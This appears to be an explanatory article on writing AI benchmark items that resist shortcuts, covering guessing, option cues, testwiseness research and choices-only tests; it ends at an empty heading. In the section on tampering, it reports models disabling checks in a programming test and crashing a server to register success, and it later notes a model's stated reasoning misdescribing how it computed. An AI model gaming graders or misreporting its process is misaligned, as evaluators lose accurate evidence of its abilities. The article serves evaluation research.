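# Designing expert evaluation items that AI models cannot solve by shortcuts

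## Evaluation items and the shortcuts they can allow

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models, and outside organisations that test them, measure ability mainly by setting questions and counting correct answers. A fixed set of such questions is called a benchmark. Many recent benchmarks consist of hard questions written by specialists in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other fields. Each question is meant to test whether a model can do a particular kind of reasoning, such as deriving a formula or showing that a problem has only one solution. A correct answer is not always good evidence of that reasoning, because a model can also reach it by reading cues in the answer options, ruling options out, guessing a likely number, extending a pattern from a few cases or searching by computer. These methods are called shortcuts, and how easily a model can use them depends largely on how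 the author designed the question.

### The parts of an item

An item is a single question in an evaluation, together with the rule for scoring the response. The stem is the part that poses the question. In a multiple-choice item, a list of options follows the stem. One option, the key, counts as correct, and the rest are distractors.

In *How to Boost Your Guessing Accuracy During Tests*, the mathematician Tanya Khovanova (2010) discusses a simple example from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), a multiple-choice contest for school students. Students add up the first 2003 positive even numbers, do the same for the first 2003 odd numbers, and must work out how much larger the even total is. The options are 0, 1, 2, 2003 and 4006. Each even number exceeds the odd number before it by 1, and there are 2003 such pairs, so the key is 2003. If the author wrote the item to test whether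 students can compare the two sums term by term, that comparison is the target reasoning, and pairing the numbers is the crux of the solution. A student who never thinks of pairing can still notice that a sum of even numbers is even and a sum of 2003 odd numbers is odd, so the difference must be odd. This eliminates three distractors and leaves only 1 and 2003.

A free-answer item has no options. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which strong AMC students go on to take, uses this format with whole-number answers. Khovanova's *Approaching the AIME Strategically* says that newcomers to the exam make more mistakes than before because they have learned to assume a result is right when it appears among the options. AI benchmarks use both multiple-choice and free-answer items. On FrontierMath, a set of 338 advanced mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI,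 the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, according to the group's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

The scoring rule is part of the item because it determines what a guess is worth. When Khovanova wrote, the AMC gave 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. A random pick among five options then earned 1.2 points on average, less than a blank. A student who could rule out one distractor broke even, and one who could rule out three, as the parity argument allows, averaged 3 points. AI benchmarks usually apply a cruder rule, giving 1 for a final answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else, including a blank. Under that rule, a wrong guess scores the same as a blank, and the score doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

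### From a correct answer to a claim about ability

The evaluator wants to conclude from a score that the model can do the target reasoning. The conclusion is only as good as the assumption that a model without that ability would seldom be right. Suppose a model can do the reasoning, and so answers correctly, on a share *r* of the items, and that on the others its best guess matches the key with probability *g*. Its expected accuracy is then

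accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*.

Suppose a model scores 50%. Let *r* be the share of items on which it can do the reasoning, and *g* its success rate on the rest. If *g* is zero, *r* is 50%. If *g* is 0.2, the rate for a random pick among five options, *r* falls to 37.5%. If a shortcut raises *g* to 0.4, *r* is about 17%. The evaluator sees only the score. *g* is easy to work out for a multiple-choice test without cues, but nobody knows it for most expert items.

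Educational measurement had terms for this problem long before language models existed. A construct is an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the scores as a measure of the construct. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not the test itself, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another.

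Messick described two ways a test score can mislead. The test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may differ because of something other than the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. These irrelevant factors can make a test too hard, as when a science test demands so much reading that it penalises poor readers. They can also make a test too easy. Messick called this "construct-irrelevant easiness", and a shortcut in an AI evaluation is a case of it. His examples are extraneous clues in the format of an item and material that some people happen to know already, such as a sight-reading exercise set on a piece the musician has practised.

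AI researchers have taken up these ideas only recently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, warned that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when construct validity is low. One standard check is convergence. If MATH, FrontierMath and the AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores on tests of other abilities. But skill at guessing numbers would also raise scores on all three, so agreement among them cannot rule out this shortcut. Messick also asked for more direct evidence that test takers use the processes the test samples, which investigators can study by having them think aloud or explain their solutions.

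Even insiders can wrongly infer from a model's numerical answers that it can write proofs. In the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, therefore expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants write proofs. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by an IMO silver medallist who has helped select contest problems, describes a test of the related model o3-mini on Hungarian school problems that call for proofs. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool, but it did somewhat worse on the school problems than the medallist had done in ninth grade. Different test conditions may explain part of the gap, since Glazer later said that OpenAI had allowed far more reasoning time than ordinary users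 get. These models are long out of date, so the results don't show what current ones can prove.

### A definition of a shortcut

Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) give the most careful definition of a shortcut, which they call "solution hacking", in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. A solution is a hack if its final answer matches the reference answer but, at an essential step, it replaces the reasoning capability the item targets with a strategy that experts in the field do not accept as a legitimate way of exercising that capability, so that nothing in the solution independently establishes the answer. They tested eleven models and judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, were hacks.

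Ren and colleagues apply the definition by asking three questions about a solution. The first is whether the shortcut replaces the crux; guessing an incidental intermediate value does not matter. The second is whether the shortcut bypasses the target reasoning or exercises it in an unfamiliar way. The third is whether the reasoning establishes the answer by itself or only shows that a candidate is compatible with some of the conditions.

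Testing candidates, quoting a formula and running a numerical search are all legitimate techniques in mathematics, so the verdict depends on the role each plays in the particular solution. The following table paraphrases pairs of cases from Ren and colleagues.

| Technique | As a shortcut | In a legitimate role |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | The solver checks a remembered answer against conditions that rival answers might also meet | Trial is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive |
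| Quoting a result | The solver asserts the very formula that the item calls on them to derive | The solver takes a standard theorem as a starting point and applies it correctly |
| Looking at cases | The solver infers a general rule from the first few | The solver covers every case or proves the rule |
| Computing numerically | A search finds the answer in place of an analysis | The computation confirms a result that the solver has already derived |
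| Simplifying | The solver silently drops a condition | The solver states and justifies an approximation that the task permits |

The definition is harder to apply than the table suggests, as one example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* shows. The item gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks the model to find them. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut, arguing that the search only shows that a candidate fits the given product. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. If the model did its arithmetic correctly, its reasoning fully established the result. The solution could then count as a shortcut only if the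 item was meant to test some other number-theoretic derivation, and it is unclear what that would be. On the stricter reading, which requires that the substitute for the crux fail to establish the answer, this solution is not a shortcut. The item may still be a poor one if its author wanted the model to use theory, since a conclusive search also solves it.

### Errors, alternative methods, luck, contamination and tampering

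Unlike an ordinary error, a shortcut may contain no wrong step. Ren and colleagues give the example of bisection, which approximates a root numerically by repeatedly halving an interval. A solver can execute it flawlessly without doing any of the analysis the item is meant to test. Conversely, an honest derivation can contain a slip that does not affect the final answer. When Ren and colleagues used a checker of individual steps to look for shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained a shortcut.

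A valid alternative method differs from the reference solution but still solves the item without a shortcut. *M*(*q*) is therefore a set of methods chosen by experts, not just the one the item's author had in mind. Olympiad contestants, for example, regularly find solutions that the proposer missed, and they don't lose marks for it.

A model that picks at random among five options is right a fifth of the time on any subject, and an evaluator can subtract that chance rate or ask the question again. A shortcut raises the chance of a correct answer by exploiting something about the item, so unlike luck, it keeps working on repeated runs and on other items built the same way. Shortcuts and luck often occur together. In the AMC example, parity rules out three options, and the model has to guess between the remaining two.

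Contamination is the presence of an item or its answer in the model's training data or in pages that it can search. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Maia Hamin and Edelman, describes cases from the records of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which models with tools found walkthroughs of security challenges on the internet. Keeping an item secret or writing a new one prevents contamination but not shortcuts, which come from the item's design and work the first time a model sees it. Recall from memory can be either contamination or a shortcut. In one case from Ren and colleagues, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope of zero natural length. It got stuck on the tensions, recalled that the curve is a parabola, and added a two-line justification. This was a shortcut rather than contamination, because the model recalled a physics result and there was no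 sign that it had seen the item before.

Tampering interferes with the scoring system. Hamin and Edelman call it "grader gaming", and their examples include models that disabled the checks in a programming test and models that crashed a server by flooding it with traffic when the task was to exploit a particular vulnerability. In their internal benchmark of such vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success of this kind. They define cheating more generally as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, which also covers many shortcuts. For an item writer, the important difference is that a shortcut yields a true answer to the question, so better security around the grader will not catch it.

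### Some hard cases

Given the item "Find all real solutions of *x*³ − *x*² + *x* − 1 = 0", one model tries *x* = 1, which works, and answers 1. The answer is correct, but the model has not ruled out two more real solutions. The same method would give a wrong answer for *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0, whose solutions are 1, 2 and 3. Another model also starts by trying 1, but then factors the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x*² + 1) and uses the fact that *x*² + 1 is never zero for real *x*. Only this second model has established the answer. Trying −1 as well would not have been enough for the first model, because a standard theorem guarantees that 1 and −1 are the only possible rational solutions, while the item concerns all real ones. Testing candidates is exhaustive only if an argument shows that every solution must be among them.

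A numerical check is harmless when the solver has already derived the result, because the derivation justifies the answer. But a check and a guess can look similar in a written solution. Ren and colleagues compare two chemistry solutions that both try out compounds. In one, the model uses the data to derive an equation linking the molar masses of the metal and the anion, then tries iron, verifies every condition and uses the equation to exclude the other candidates. In the other, the model has to identify a thallium salt, recalls thallium sulphate, and confirms that it is 81% metal by mass. It never computes the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), although these two divisions would have excluded both compounds. The model therefore used the mass percentage only to confirm a compound it had recalled, when the percentage was meant to determine which compound it was.

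The order of the written steps may also differ from the order in which the model worked. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit the process that produced the answer. Researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, on sums such as 36 + 59 and found that it combined calculation with something like a lookup table of approximate results. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. The three questions from Ren and colleagues therefore apply to the solution as written. A valid written derivation establishes its answer, wherever the idea came from, but it is weaker evidence about what the model will do on the next item.

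Eliminating options is the hardest shortcut to classify. Ren and colleagues list it among the benign techniques, but an example from Khovanova tests that judgement. An AMC item asks for the product of all odd positive integers below 10,000. The key is 10000!/(2⁵⁰⁰⁰ · 5000!), which can be derived directly by dividing 10000! by the product of the even numbers up to 10,000. Khovanova instead picks a prime just under 5000, which must divide the product exactly once, and counts how often it divides each option. This excludes three distractors, and checking the primes above 5000 excludes the last. Every step is sound, but the argument proves the key right only if one of the five options is correct, an assumption that comes from the test format. Khovanova concedes that the method would never produce the formula. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can recognise a correct formula may count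 this as full success. If the evaluator wants to know whether the model can derive the formula, elimination replaces the crux, and calling it benign is too generous.

### Is informed guessing part of expertise?

Many mathematicians would object that this undervalues guessing. In *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* (preface dated 1953), George Polya told students to learn guessing as well as proving. He argued that finished mathematics consists of proofs, but a mathematician has to guess a theorem before proving it, and guess the idea of the proof before filling in the details. Khovanova similarly defends what she calls educated guessing, which uses the content of the problem, because even a rough estimate of an unknown answer can be progress in research. She thinks much less of "meta-guessing", where the student looks only at the options, because it teaches no mathematics.

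Fourteen mathematicians read 29 of o3-mini's reasoning traces for Epoch AI. One credited the model with a "mathematician-like sense of curiosity" and an eye for quick experiments that help it start on a problem. These experiments were good mathematical practice, but in one trace the model arrived at a correct conjecture and used it to get the correct answer without attempting a proof, which a human mathematician would have done next. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing", and it occurred in a substantial minority of the traces that reached a correct answer.

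Kevin Buzzard argued against numerical items in *Proof or Bluff* (2025), an online discussion that Floris van Doorn started among users of the proof checker Lean. He said that deriving a number rigorously is far harder than making an educated guess, so benchmarks like FrontierMath overstate how well models can do mathematics, if mathematics means what mathematicians do. He credited a related point to the mathematician Daniel Litt and compared writing such items to inventing an extraordinary compression algorithm, because a single number has to stand for a long piece of correct reasoning.

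Polya would probably not have disagreed with Buzzard. He writes in the same preface that in strict reasoning "the principal thing is to distinguish a proof from a guess", and an expert who guesses well normally knows which of the two they have. A final-answer score gives a correct answer the same mark whether it was guessed or proved. The objection therefore shows that guessing is a skill worth having, and even worth testing, but not that a score which mixes guessing with derivation measures derivation.

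Whether a guess should count depends on what someone wants to claim from the score. Messick's example is the ability to communicate mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of a broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. *SenseMath* (2026) sets out to measure skill with numerical shortcuts, testing whether models can use them, recognise where they apply and write problems that permit them. Most models could tell, in 91–100% of cases, whether a given solution had used a shortcut. They were poor at judging in advance whether a problem allowed one, and 33–62% of the problems they wrote to contain a shortcut did not contain one. Good guessing evidently involves several skills, and an evaluator who cares about it will learn more from items written to test it than from accidental successes on items about proof. Ren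 and colleagues likewise apply their definition only to items that target a derivation, because on a question of factual recall, retrieving the answer from memory is the intended method.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, a standard account of validation in education, adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. "This model often returns the right number on problems like these" is a modest claim, and a final-answer score supports it almost directly, even if some of the right answers were guesses. For some purposes that claim is enough. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* grants that engineering fields care a great deal about mathematics that only has to give the right result. Where a user can easily check each answer, a model that guesses well is nearly as useful as one that derives its answers. "This model can derive results that nobody has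 checked" is a much larger claim. If the same score is used to support it, every correct guess counts as evidence for an ability that the model did not use.

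## How human examinees use flaws in a test to gain marks

Since the 1950s, education researchers have studied how people take shortcuts on tests, mostly multiple-choice ones. Thorndike observed in 1951 that "a keen eye for secondary and extraneous cues" would help on many tests, especially poorly constructed ones, and suggested that it made the scores less valid. This skill is usually called testwiseness. *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English* (Yang, 2000) reviews the later research, including the definition that researchers quote most often, from Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965). They defined testwiseness as a person's capacity to use the characteristics and format of a test, or of the situation in which they take it, to get a high score. They added that it is logically independent of knowledge of the subject.

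Researchers have not fully agreed on what testwiseness is. Nguyen (2003), in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, lists rival names such as "test sophistication" and "testmanship", and sorts the definitions by whether they treat testwiseness as a trait of the person, a product of quirks in the test, or a combination of the two. The combined view best fits how cues work, since a flaw in an item helps only examinees who notice it.

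### Skills for any test and skills for a particular writer

Millman, Bishop and Ebel divided testwiseness into skills that work on any test and skills that depend on who wrote the test or why. The general skills include managing time, by working quickly, keeping to a schedule and marking difficult items for later, and avoiding errors, by reading the directions and checking answers. They also include knowing when to guess, and the main rule is to guess whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty.

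The last general skill is deduction. Examinees can eliminate options they know are wrong. If two options imply each other, neither can be the only correct answer, and if two contradict each other, at most one is correct. Examinees who know that two statements are true can consider only the options that include both. They may also find useful information in other items on the test.

Two kinds of skill depend on the test writer. Examinees can work out what the writer intended and answer at the level of sophistication the writer expected, which matters when an expert could quibble with every option. They can also exploit the writer's habits, such as making the key longer than the distractors or placing it in the middle.

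Managing time well and reading carefully stop examinees from losing marks for reasons unrelated to the subject, so a test measures knowledge better if everyone has these skills. Guessing, deduction and the use of cues can earn marks that the examinee's knowledge would not have earned. Deduction is more dependable than using cues. If an item has exactly one correct answer, two equivalent options must both be wrong, whereas the longest option is only probably right.

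### The main cues

The invented items below are about a fictional town called Marrin, so nobody can answer them from knowledge. Researchers who build tests of testwiseness similarly choose obscure or made-up content so that only the cues can help.

*Why did Marrin's merchants close their canal in 1741? (a) War. (b) Fire. (c) Silt was building up faster than the tolls could pay for its removal. (d) Disease.* Option (c) is the best guess because it is the longest. A writer tends to add detail and qualifications to the correct answer to make it defensible, while a distractor only has to be wrong.

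*The main tool of Marrin's shipwrights was an (a) adze, (b) hammer, (c) saw, (d) plane.* Only "adze" can follow "an". Writers make this mistake when they finish the stem with the key in mind and add the distractors afterwards.

*Marrin's salt tax fell mainly on (a) weavers, (b) shepherds, (c) printers, (d) salt merchants.* The key, (d), repeats the word "salt" from the stem. A repeated meaning can give the answer away just as well. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness and the English Listening Test Scores* (Tsuchihira, 2008) reproduces an item that asks what Dickens's *Hard Times* is about, and one of the options, "the difficult life of a factory worker", echoes "Hard" with "difficult".

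*Which statement about Marrin's guilds is true? (a) All guild masters were elected. (b) Guilds never admitted outsiders. (c) Guilds usually trained apprentices for several years. (d) Only guilds could own ships.* A single exception would make (a), (b) or (d) false, but (c) says only "usually", so it is the best guess. Absolute terms help only examinees who take them as a sign that an option is wrong. Two studies in the 1970s found that Chinese students tended to choose options with absolute terms, whereas American students rejected them, although Yang warns that translating the tests may have affected the results.

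*How long did the siege of Marrin last? (a) Less than a month. (b) Less than a year. (c) Two to three years. (d) More than five years.* If (a) were true, (b) would also be true, so (a) cannot be the only correct answer. Examinees can rule out more options when several are near-synonyms. Another item in Tsuchihira's paper asks why some tribesmen were easily frightened by soldiers, and offers "not warlike", "non-aggressive", "peace-loving" and "unarmed". The first three mean almost the same thing, which leaves "unarmed".

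*After the harbour reform of 1702, the price of grain in Marrin (a) rose, (b) fell, (c) appeared in a weekly bulletin, (d) included a fee for storage.* Item writers often create a wrong option by reversing the correct answer, so either (a) or (b) is probably correct. An examinee who guesses between them has about a one in two chance of being right, instead of one in four.

*The colours of Marrin's flag were (a) red and gold, (b) red and white, (c) blue and gold, (d) red and black.* Red appears three times, gold twice and every other colour once, so the options converge on "red and gold". This happens when a writer changes one part of the key at a time, which is a natural way to make distractors plausible.

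The last cue is an item that gives away the answer to another. For example, item 12 might be "When did Marrin's mint open?" and item 30 might begin "When Marrin's mint opened in 1688". According to Yang, reviewers of two national achievement tests found that 20% of the items in one and 6% in the other were open to this shortcut.

### Where writers put the key

The position of an option can also be a cue. *Guess where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that people writing a single question tend to put the correct answer in a middle position, and that people answering one tend to look for it there. Both groups preferred the middle to the ends by as much as 3 or 4 to 1. Makers of real tests remove most of this bias from the placement of correct answers by key balancing, which means rearranging the options so that the correct answer appears in each position about equally often. Examinees still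 favour the middle when they guess, which can make questions with the correct answer there easier and less able to separate strong examinees from weak ones.

Balancing the answer key can also give examinees a cue. Suppose a 20-item test has four options per item, and the writer has put the correct answer in each position exactly five times. An examinee who is sure of 18 answers, and has counted five As, five Bs, five Cs and three Ds, can infer that both remaining answers are D. Assigning positions at random avoids both this problem and the bias towards the middle.

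The correct answer, or key, is unevenly spread across option positions in some collections of items but not in others. In one set of accounting questions with five options, the last option was the key only 5% of the time. *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues, 2006) cites that case but reports an even spread in 2,770 items from a nursing department. It is still unclear how much position affects examinees' answers. *Position of Correct Option and Distractors Impacts Responses to Multiple-Choice Items* (Dartnell, Toledo and colleagues) suggests that this is because few studies have moved both the key and the distractors in large, realistic tests.

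### Measuring and teaching testwiseness

Gibb built the first full test of testwiseness in 1964. It had 70 multiple-choice items on unfamiliar history, ten for each of seven cues: words shared by the stem and key, absurd distractors, absolute terms, a more precise key, a longer key, grammatical mismatch and giveaways from other items. The 101 college students trained in the cues scored significantly higher than the 92 who were not. The test's internal consistency was also higher in the trained group, at 0.90 against 0.72. This measure is close to 1 when the items rank people in much the same way and close to 0 when they do not.

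In *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*, Harvill (1985) developed a shorter test with medical content. Its two alternative forms each had 24 items, four for each of six cues: similar options, umbrella terms (options broad enough to include the others), giveaways, convergence, the length of the key, and words shared by the stem and key. Thirty-nine new medical students averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other. Internal consistency was 0.65 for each form and 0.79 for the two combined, and scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68. Harvill doubted whether the convergence items should stay in the test. The small sample makes these figures imprecise, and four items per cue are too few to learn much about which cues an individual can use.

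Other tests of testwiseness have been less consistent. Rogers and Bateson gave 24 items to 936 final-year school students in Canada and obtained only 0.37, and Tsuchihira obtained 0.39 with a translated test given to 67 Japanese university students. This is partly because deduction often leaves two or three options, so the final choice depends on luck. Testwiseness also seems to be a collection of skills. In a study of 95 sixth-grade pupils, Diamond and Evans found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.33 between scores on five different cues. Someone who misses one cue may well notice another, so an item writer has to check for each cue separately.

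Schoolchildren seem to learn much of the skill without special training. A study that followed 1,049 American pupils found that they improved steadily from grade 5 to grade 8 and little afterwards, although large differences between individuals remained.

Training has raised scores in several studies, but some of them used tests of testwiseness rather than ordinary examinations. Gibb's students improved on a test full of planted cues, and Harvill's test of testwiseness showed that nursing and medical students had gained from instruction. These results show that people can learn to use cues when they are present, but not how much the training would help on an ordinary examination. Smith (1982) came closer to measuring this by using a verbal section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. High-school students taught to look for convergence among the options did significantly better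 on it than a group taught other test-taking skills. Because both groups had received some coaching, extra practice or confidence is a less likely explanation for the difference.

Correlations between testwiseness and ordinary test scores are harder to interpret. Tsuchihira found a correlation of 0.38 with scores on the listening section of the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), so differences in one score account for about 14% of the variation in the other. But the test of testwiseness was partly in English, so students with better English may have understood both tests better, as Tsuchihira acknowledges.

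### Answering without the passage or the stem

A direct way to look for shortcuts is to remove the material that examinees are supposed to use. Powers and Leung (1995) gave high-school seniors SAT reading-comprehension questions without the passages. The students scored above chance, partly by looking for answers that were consistent across all the questions on a passage. Suppose one question is about the author's attitude to a reform and the next is about the author's doubts about it. It's clear from the second question that the author had doubts, so "enthusiastic" can't be the answer to the first. Examinees can also piece together a rough account of the passage from a whole set of questions and choose the options that fit.

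Smith removed even more, showing adult examinees only the options and asking them to choose the one they thought was correct. Smith illustrated the idea with the options "before breakfast", "on a full stomach", "with meals" and "before going to bed". Two of these concern food, one concerns the time of day, and the key, "before breakfast", concerns both. The adults chose the correct options more often than chance, and researchers now apply the same check to AI models.

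A score above chance does not prove that an item is badly written, because some students may already have known facts about the topic of an SAT passage. That is still a problem for a reading test, where marks are meant to reflect what students understood from the passage. The same marks might be deserved on a test of subject knowledge.

### Partial knowledge makes cues more useful

Millman, Bishop and Ebel called testwiseness logically independent of subject knowledge, yet they also noted that deduction and most uses of cues require some of it. An examinee can't discard an absurd option without knowing enough to see that it is absurd. Rogers and Bateson argued in 1991 that testwiseness works best in combination with partial knowledge, meaning knowledge that is too limited to identify the key directly. They described an examinee's total score as

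*X* = *K* + *G* + *T* + *E*,

where *K* is the number of items answered correctly from knowledge, *G* the number from random guesses, *T* the number from testwise reasoning that leads to a single option, and *E* the number from educated guesses among the options that remain after some elimination. A test is meant to elicit *K*. In interviews with 77 of their students, Rogers and Bateson found that most of those who did not know an answer eliminated one or more options, using both partial knowledge and testwiseness, and then guessed among the rest.

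Suppose two of an item's four options mean the same thing. An examinee who notices this but knows nothing about the subject can discard both and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. An examinee who misses the synonyms but knows that one of the other two options is wrong has a 33% chance. An examinee who notices the synonyms and also knows that the other option is wrong is left with only the correct answer. Compared with the 25% chance of a random guess, noticing the synonyms adds 25 percentage points and knowing the subject adds about 8, but together they add 75.

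*The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students* (Downing, 2005) includes an example item in which students must choose the effect that will not occur after treatment with chlorpheniramine, an antihistamine. The options are dry mouth, sedation, a decrease in gastric acid production, drowsiness and "all of the above". A student who knows only that the drug makes people sleepy can eliminate sedation, drowsiness and "all of the above", which raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 50%.

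Yang found a similar combination of skill and knowledge among 390 Chinese students preparing for the TOEFL. The students took a practice test and a separate test of testwiseness. Forty of them, 23 testwise and 17 not, then thought aloud while answering selected items. The testwise students used cues more often and more effectively, but they also knew more and searched more persistently. Yang judged 48–64% of the listening and reading items to be open to testwiseness, and students did significantly better on these than on the others. However, Yang had partly used the students' own responses to decide which items were open to testwiseness, so this comparison is not fully independent.

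The effect may also depend on the subject. *Comparison of Ability Estimates* (Tomkowicz, 2000) analysed the responses of 4,000 high-school students in chemistry and social studies. In chemistry, items on which students could eliminate distractors were easier than the others. The difference was smaller in social studies. The two kinds of item covered different material, which may partly explain these results.

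### Rules for writing items

Most advice to item writers comes from textbooks. Haladyna and Downing (1989) derived a set of rules from 46 of them. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) revised the set to 31 guidelines and compared them with 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. One guideline tells writers to avoid six kinds of clue: absolute terms, options that repeat wording from the stem, grammatical mismatches, a correct answer that stands out, pairs or triplets of options that point to the correct answer, and absurd options. Others ask for options of similar length that do not overlap, and for items that do not depend on each other. The guidelines also tell writers to base distractors on typical student mistakes, which gives examinees with partial knowledge a reason to choose them.

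The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), an American testing organisation, divides technical flaws into those related to testwiseness and those that add irrelevant difficulty. This matches Messick's distinction between irrelevant factors that make a test too easy and those that make it too hard. *Multiple-Choice-Item Formats* (2003), a chapter of the NBME's guide, says that writers must avoid both kinds of flaw for scores to be valid, however important an item's content is.

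Tarrant and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist. They collected 32 common guidelines, tried them on 250 nursing items and kept the 19 that at least one item violated. Four reviewers then applied these rules to all 2,770 items and settled disagreements by discussion. The table lists the flaws in order of frequency, with the reason for each rule.

| Flaw | Share of items | Reason for the rule |
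|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous or unclear wording | 7.5% | It can mislead examinees who know the answer |
| Negative stem ("not", "except") | 6.9% | It confuses some examinees, and the key may be obviously wrong as a statement |
| Implausible distractors | 6.6% | Examinees discard them and guess among fewer options |
| Unnecessary information | 6.1% | The answer should require everything in the stem |
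| Several correct answers, or none | 5.6% | An item should have exactly one best answer |
| Longest option is the key | 4.8% | Extra detail points to the key |
| Logical cue | 4.6% | The stem may ask for a drug when only one or two options are drugs |
| Word shared by stem and key | 4.0% | The repetition points to the key |
| Unfocused stem | 3.1% | It does not pose a clear question |
| Options are a series of true/false statements | 2.8% | The problem should be in the stem |
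| "All of the above" | 1.8% | Knowing that two options are correct is enough |
| Vague terms ("often") | 1.7% | People disagree about what they mean |
| Absolute terms ("never") | 1.7% | Examinees learn to reject them |
| "None of the above" | 1.0% | It tests only the ability to spot wrong answers |
| Numbers or dates out of order | 0.9% | Options should follow a logical sequence |
| Blank in the middle of a sentence | 0.5% | Examinees have to guess the missing word |
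| Combinations ("A and C only") | 0.3% | Rejecting one answer eliminates every combination that includes it |
| Grammatical cue | 0.3% | Some distractors do not fit the stem |
| Convergence cue | 0.2% | Parts of the key recur in the distractors |

Nine of these flaws mainly help examinees to guess: implausible distractors, a long key, logical cues, shared words, "all of the above", absolute terms, combinations, grammatical cues and convergence. Together they make up 679 of the 1,683 flaws that Tarrant and colleagues found (about 40%). The table shows how often writers made each mistake, not how many marks examinees gained from it, so the rarest flaws are not necessarily the least harmful.

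Few item-writing rules have strong support from research. Frey, Petersen and colleagues (2005), in *Item-writing rules*, found 40 rules on which at least two of 20 textbooks agreed, but only four had consistent research support. They also note that two of the four rules with uncontradicted support in the 2002 review rested on a single study each. One supported rule is to use three to five options, because adding more brings little benefit. Frey and colleagues class ten other rules as defences against testwiseness, so at most three of those ten can have consistent support.

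Researchers have studied the format of items more thoroughly than their cues. Downing reports that experiments and other studies have generally found unfocused stems and combinations of answers to be harmful, with mixed results for negative stems, "all of the above" and "none of the above". The advice against long keys, shared words and grammatical mismatches relies more on agreement among experts. This matters less because Gibb's study shows that people can use such cues, and removing them takes the writer little effort. Frey and colleagues agree with an earlier handbook that some rules "make sense regardless of the outcome of empirical studies".

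### Effects on scores and pass rates

Flawed items are common in examinations that affect students' careers. Tarrant and colleagues found at least one flaw in 46.2% of their nursing items. The rate was 48.9% for items that tested recall or basic comprehension and 18.6% for those that required application or analysis. The researchers suggest that writing more demanding items in itself removes many flaws, but careful writers may also be more likely to write such items. *The Prevalence of Item Construction Flaws in Medical School Examinations* (2017) reports a lower overall rate, about one item in five, at one large medical school. The overwhelming majority of those flaws were poor distractors.

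Downing examined how flawed items affected results in four medical school examinations. Three judges, who did not know how students had performed, classified 100 of the 219 items as flawed. Downing scored the flawed and standard items separately, using pass marks that the teachers had set before each examination. The flawed items were harder than the standard ones by 4, 7 and 15 percentage points in three examinations and equally hard in the fourth. Of 749 results, 646 (86%) were passes on the standard items and 574 (77%) were passes on the flawed ones. In 102 cases a student passed the standard items but failed the flawed ones, and the reverse happened in 30.

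Downing concluded that examiners might have wrongly failed as many as 10–15% of students because of flawed items. That estimate is uncertain because one examination accounts for 62 of the 72 extra failures, and because the standard and flawed items were different questions, so their content may explain some of the extra failures. Scores on short sets of items also differ by chance, and one examination had only 14 standard items. A stronger study would randomly split a class in half and give one half an item with the flaw and the other half the same item without it.

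Flaws made these examinations harder, whereas cues should make them easier. The reason is probably the kind of flaw. Unfocused or negative stems appeared in 67 of Downing's 100 flawed items, and few of the others contained the cues described above. The results are therefore little evidence of how many marks students gain from a long key or a shared word, but they do show why an item writer cannot find cues from difficulty alone. A confusing stem can lower the marks of students who know the subject while a cue raises the marks of students who don't, so an item with both flaws may have an ordinary success rate.

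## What the answer options reveal when the question is hidden

Researchers hide an item's stem, as Smith did with adult examinees, to check whether the options alone point to the key, which the item's success rate does not show. In the AI version, usually called the blind or choices-only test, a model sees only the options and must pick the one most likely to be correct. Its blind accuracy is the share of items it gets right. With four options, random picks would be right 25% of the time.

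*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) showed that large language models could do well on this test after seeing only a few examples. In 11 of 12 cases, their accuracy without the question was significantly above the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common answer. Larger models tended to score higher. A model may get such a result by finding something in the wording of the options that points to the correct answer, or by favoring one position when the correct answer is often there.

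### Separating position from content

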